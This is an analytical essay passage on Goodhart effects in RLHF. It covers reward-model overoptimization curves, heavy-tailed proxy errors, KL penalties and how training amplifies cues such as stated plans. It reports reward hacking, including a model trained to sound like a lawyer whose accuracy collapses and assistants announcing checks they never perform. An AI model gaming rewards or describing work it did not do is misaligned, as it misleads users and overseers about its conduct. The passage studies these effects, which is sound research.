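Agency cues might lose some validity at every step of approval training, or only under strong optimization. A developer could stop training before it does any damage only if the second pattern holds. Both patterns occur, and which one researchers find depends partly on what they measure.

### Correlation, slope and average

Suppose an assistant drafts several replies and the user sees the one with the strongest cue. As in the earlier example, the cue equals goal-directedness plus independent noise, each normally distributed with variance 1. Three quantities then behave differently.

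| Number of drafts | Correlation between cue and goal-directedness | Slope | Average goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 1.77 |

Choosing between two drafts is enough to lower the correlation, and each further doubling of the number of drafts lowers it by a little less. The slope stays the same, and the average keeps rising. Someone who measured only the correlation would therefore conclude that validity falls from the start, but would see only improvement if they measured only the average.

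Other mechanisms affect the correlation, slope and average differently. In the example of stated plans, making a tenth of all systems state a plan regardless of their goals lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.54. The slope, here the gap in goal-directedness between systems that state a plan and systems that don't, fell from 60 percentage points to 55. The average did not change, because half of the systems still had goals.

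Brunswik's validity is the correlation between a cue and the trait it indicates, so a cue to goal-directedness can lose validity while the assistant becomes steadily more goal-directed. This loss affects users who compare replies to decide which one to trust, because they depend on the correlation. A user who acts on a single reply is mainly affected by the assistant's average goal-directedness.

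### How common large errors are

How far the correlation falls depends on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. In most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models, the measure equals the goal plus independent noise, and people keep a shrinking fraction of cases, those that score highest on the measure.

When the noise is normally distributed, errors become rare very quickly as they get larger, and the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. By the range-restriction formula, a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal overall still correlates at 0.54 among the top 1% of cases and at 0.36 among the top one in a million.

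With exponential noise, the correlation can vanish. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let the goal take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, so a case needs noise to score above 1. Exponential noise is memoryless, which means that the amount by which a case exceeds a threshold has the same distribution however much noise the case needed to reach it. Above a score of 1, cases with high and low goals therefore have the same distribution of scores, and the correlation is zero. If the noise averages 0.2, the overall correlation is 0.82 and the top 20% of cases score above 1. The average goal among those cases is 0.81, and stricter selection doesn't raise it.

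Power-law noise produces enormous errors more often, and it can make the correlation negative. The more of this noise a case needed to reach the threshold, the further it exceeds the threshold on average. If the density of the noise falls with the fourth power of its size, a case that needed noise of x exceeds the threshold by an average of x/2. With a threshold of 3, a case with a goal of 1 needed noise of 2 and scores 4 on average, while a case with a goal of 0 needed noise of 3 and scores 4.5. Among the selected cases, a higher score now indicates a lower goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation can fall to about −0.5. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal first rises and then falls back to the level that random selection would give.

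Under a rule of thumb for noise with thick tails, an overall correlation of 0.9 supports selecting no more than about the top 49% of cases, and a correlation of 0.99 no more than about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Taken literally, the rule would forbid any selection on a measure with a correlation below 0.71. But the proofs behind it concern small errors, so for cues as weak as a stated plan, the rule is a reason for caution but can't be used to calculate a safe cutoff.

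Their simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows that a measure can correlate strongly with a goal overall and still select a poor result. The goal was a user's satisfaction over 100 rounds of recommendations. The measure was the same, except that it underestimated how much earlier recommendations would change the user's stated taste. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the goal and the measure correlated at 0.8. The best version had a goal value of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of only 986.

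### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, protects against such errors. KL divergence measures how far the optimized model has moved from the starting model. To calculate it, one divides the probability of each reply under the optimized model by its probability under the starting model, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the replies the optimized model writes.

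If the reward's errors have a heavy tail, the divergence penalty can fail completely. A model can raise its average reward by any amount, with almost no divergence, by moving a tiny amount of probability onto replies with enormous errors, and its true quality is then no better than before training. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit.

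Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models. Both models scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, although one result was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences with extreme scores, but found only sequences with modest scores that the chat model would almost never write.

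This is mildly reassuring about the models tested, but the researchers could observe only the tails of the scores and had to infer the tails of the errors from them. The errors also concern quality, and nobody has similarly studied how far agency cues can diverge from goal-directedness.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Even when errors are light-tailed, stronger selection can stop improving the goal if the errors depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of the goal, but occur only in cases near the middle. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from middling cases with large positive errors. Similarly, if assistants that do moderately careful work described it in widely varying terms, while the most careful ones always described theirs plainly, the most impressive-sounding plans would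 come from the moderately careful assistants.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and track the average goal separately from the correlation. They call a Goodhart effect benign if the correlation vanishes while the goal still rises to its maximum, as in the table of drafts above. In a weak effect the average goal stays below some limit, and in a strong one it falls to its minimum. They prove that the effect is benign when the goal and the noise are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, even if the two are correlated.

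When errors depend on the goal, lighter-tailed errors can do more damage than heavier-tailed ones, which reverses the usual pattern. In another of their models, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so strong selection drives the average goal value towards zero. Doubling an already high threshold cuts that average to about a quarter for one heavy-tailed error distribution, and to about a sixteenth for another with a lighter tail. Predicting how a cue will fail therefore requires knowing which systems produce the errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

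### The curve that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, is the classic measurement of these effects. Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it choose between pairs of replies, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of these proxies and recorded how the gold-standard model scored the results.

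The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

For reinforcement learning, it followed

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the reward model and its training data. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

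The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates n | Distance d | Gold score | Gain per further unit of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.27 |

The score starts to fall only after about 1,400 candidates, which looks like a failure under strong optimization. But the gain from each further unit of distance shrinks at a constant rate from the start. The same curve supports both answers, depending on whether validity is judged by the average or by the return on further optimization.

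The OpenAI researchers connect the constant a with regressional Goodhart, because the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score shows how much of the apparent gain is noise. Regression with normally distributed noise would never make the gold score fall, so they attribute the decline, and therefore b, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the errors depend on quality, because replies that the proxy overrates may tend to have features people dislike.

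Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also reduced the damage, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The formulas also suggest that retraining the reward model on fresh ratings at k evenly spaced points during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by b × d × ln k, provided the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The losses associated with a would remain, so new ratings would help against extremal failures but not against regression.

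These results concern quality as scored by a model. The experiment did not measure goal-directedness, so it does not directly show when a stated plan stops indicating a goal. It also could not detect features that mislead human raters, because the gold-standard model was trained on human judgments and may repeat the raters' mistakes.

### Later measurements

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were proportional to that square root, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by about 40%. The pattern held when they made the preferences noisy enough to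 reverse a third of the labels.

The theory implies that developers should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the proxy provides no more information, and further optimization may do harm. The level at which optimization becomes "strong" therefore depends on how much raters have judged the trait in question. The same amount can be safe for a trait they have judged thousands of times and excessive for one they were never asked about, such as goal-directedness.

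True quality can follow different curves as optimization against a proxy gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy is not enough to produce this pattern. For example, a reward model that scores every reply one point too high still picks the best reply. Citing work by Khalaf and co-workers, the paper lists four possible courses for true quality: steady improvement, a rise followed by a decline, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

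Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, found an immediate decline in accuracy when they trained a language model to sound like a lawyer. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. After 15 of 476 training steps, the model answered 50% of 84 yes-or-no legal questions correctly, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 44% after 30 steps and 33% after 45. In a larger test of 320 questions, it fell from 50% to 7% by the end of training.

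Most of the final collapse happened because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its replies had grown to the length limit, which may have cut off the last line, where the answer belonged. The study was also a single training run, and its criterion was legal correctness. Still, it shows that a cue-based reward can do harm within the first tenth of training, without any initial improvement.

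The result probably differs from the OpenAI curve because the proxies differ. The OpenAI reward models had learned to predict the gold score, so optimizing for their scores was bound to raise the gold score for a while. Sahoo and Shenk's reward had no such connection to correctness. Approval training resembles the OpenAI experiment when the criterion is quality, but it is closer to Sahoo and Shenk's when the criterion is goal-directedness, because nobody trains the reward model to predict goal-directedness. Any early rise in goal-directedness would be a by-product of rewarding good answers.

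### Whether weak optimization is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical support for the view that only extreme optimization does harm. It studies systems that maximize an imperfect objective defined purely by outcomes, and proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will tend to produce catastrophic results, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained robot will probably fall over, but a superintelligent one with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and yields valuable results.

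They judge outcomes by their value to the designer, and they count as catastrophic only outcomes far worse than a loss of information. A system too weak to harm anybody can still learn to write "I will first check the data" without checking anything. Weak optimization can therefore be safe in their sense and still make agency cues less valid.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and what people really want, and nobody can write the latter down as a formula. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because strong Goodhart failure is a plausible default. The mathematics does not establish that default, and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against it. Their claim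 that the breaking point can't be predicted is more convincing. For agency cues, though, developers could do without a prediction if they measured validity during training. This could be possible even if human values resist measurement, since developers can count, for example, how often an announced check takes place.

The pressure on a single cue is also much weaker than the pressure on the reward score, so even extreme selection on the score may select only weakly for the cue. If a cue correlates with the score at 0.1 and both are normally distributed, picking the best of 60,000 replies by score raises the cue by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Picking the stronger of two replies by the cue itself would raise it by 0.56.

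### The order in which the mechanisms act

The causal mechanism can act from the first training step, and validity can even fall fastest at the start, as in the example of systems that state plans. The early decline reported by Sahoo and Shenk fits this pattern, though the length limit makes it imperfect evidence.

Regression also begins immediately, but its effect grows gradually and stays small for a cue that barely affects ratings.

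An extremal failure can occur only after training has moved cues, or combinations of them, out of their familiar range. In the OpenAI experiment, quality began to decline late. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the decline would begin sooner with less feedback. Unfamiliar combinations can also appear before any single cue becomes extreme.

The adversarial mechanism depends less on the amount of optimization than on who produces the cue. A company can adapt to users' habits of judgement before training starts, but a model can do so only once it can reason about its judges. With a model, the failure may therefore appear suddenly, because a more capable model can start adapting to a rule that earlier models never took into account.

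This order is an inference from how the four mechanisms work, since no study has followed one agency cue through all of them. If it is right, stopping training early protects well against extremal failures, moderately against regression, and hardly at all against a second cause that appeared in the first steps. Stopping early also can't restore validity that a cue lost before then, when the model learned to imitate dialogues.

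### Why some cues fail before others

Training does not put equal pressure on every cue. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how much a behaviour changes under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their subject is agreement with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any feature of a reply. When optimization is weak,

change in frequency ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

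Here β is the optimization pressure, p is the share of the starting model's replies that have the feature, and the reward gap is how much higher those replies score on average than the others. A cue spreads quickly if raters like it and the model already produces it sometimes. With the same reward gap, a cue present in half of the replies changes about 13 times as fast as one present in 2% of them. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

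Stronger pressure can reverse the direction of the change, because a few replies with very high scores then count for more than the average. Suppose half of a model's replies state a wish, and replies that don't always score 0. Of the replies that do, 95% score −0.5 because the wish is slightly annoying, and 5% score 5 because it comes at exactly the right moment. Replies that state a wish score lower on average, so under weak pressure (β = 0.1) they become slightly rarer. Under stronger pressure (β = 1), they make up 89% of all replies. The mild dislike of human-like tone in preference data is therefore a poor guide to how intensive training would affect stated wishes.

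How easily a model can produce a cue also affects how much training increases it. Sahoo and Shenk put three cues on a common scale and gave citations a weight of 1.0 in the reward, jargon 0.7 and length 0.3. Length rose most, by 1.84 standard deviations, followed by jargon at 0.73 and citations at 0.56, the reverse of the order of their weights. A model can make almost any answer longer, but before training it gave only about one citation in every 18 answers, so there were few for the reward to reinforce.

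The stated plan seems to be the agency cue most vulnerable to losing validity, because it is easy to produce, assistants already produce it often, and its reward gap is probably positive. Stated wishes are just as easy to produce, but their reward gap is probably smaller and may change sign. Adjusting to new circumstances should stay valid longest, because it is harder to produce.

A cue can become more common without losing validity if the goal it indicates becomes more common too. Shapira and colleagues' formula describes an idealized form of training that only changes the probabilities of replies the starting model could already write, while real training can teach a model to announce checks in situations where it never makes them. Researchers could still apply the formula before training begins, because it requires only the starting model's replies and their scores. They could collect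 replies to the request about expenses, separate those in which the announced check takes place from those in which it doesn't, and compare the two groups' scores. If the two groups score equally well, the reward does not favor making the check over only announcing it.
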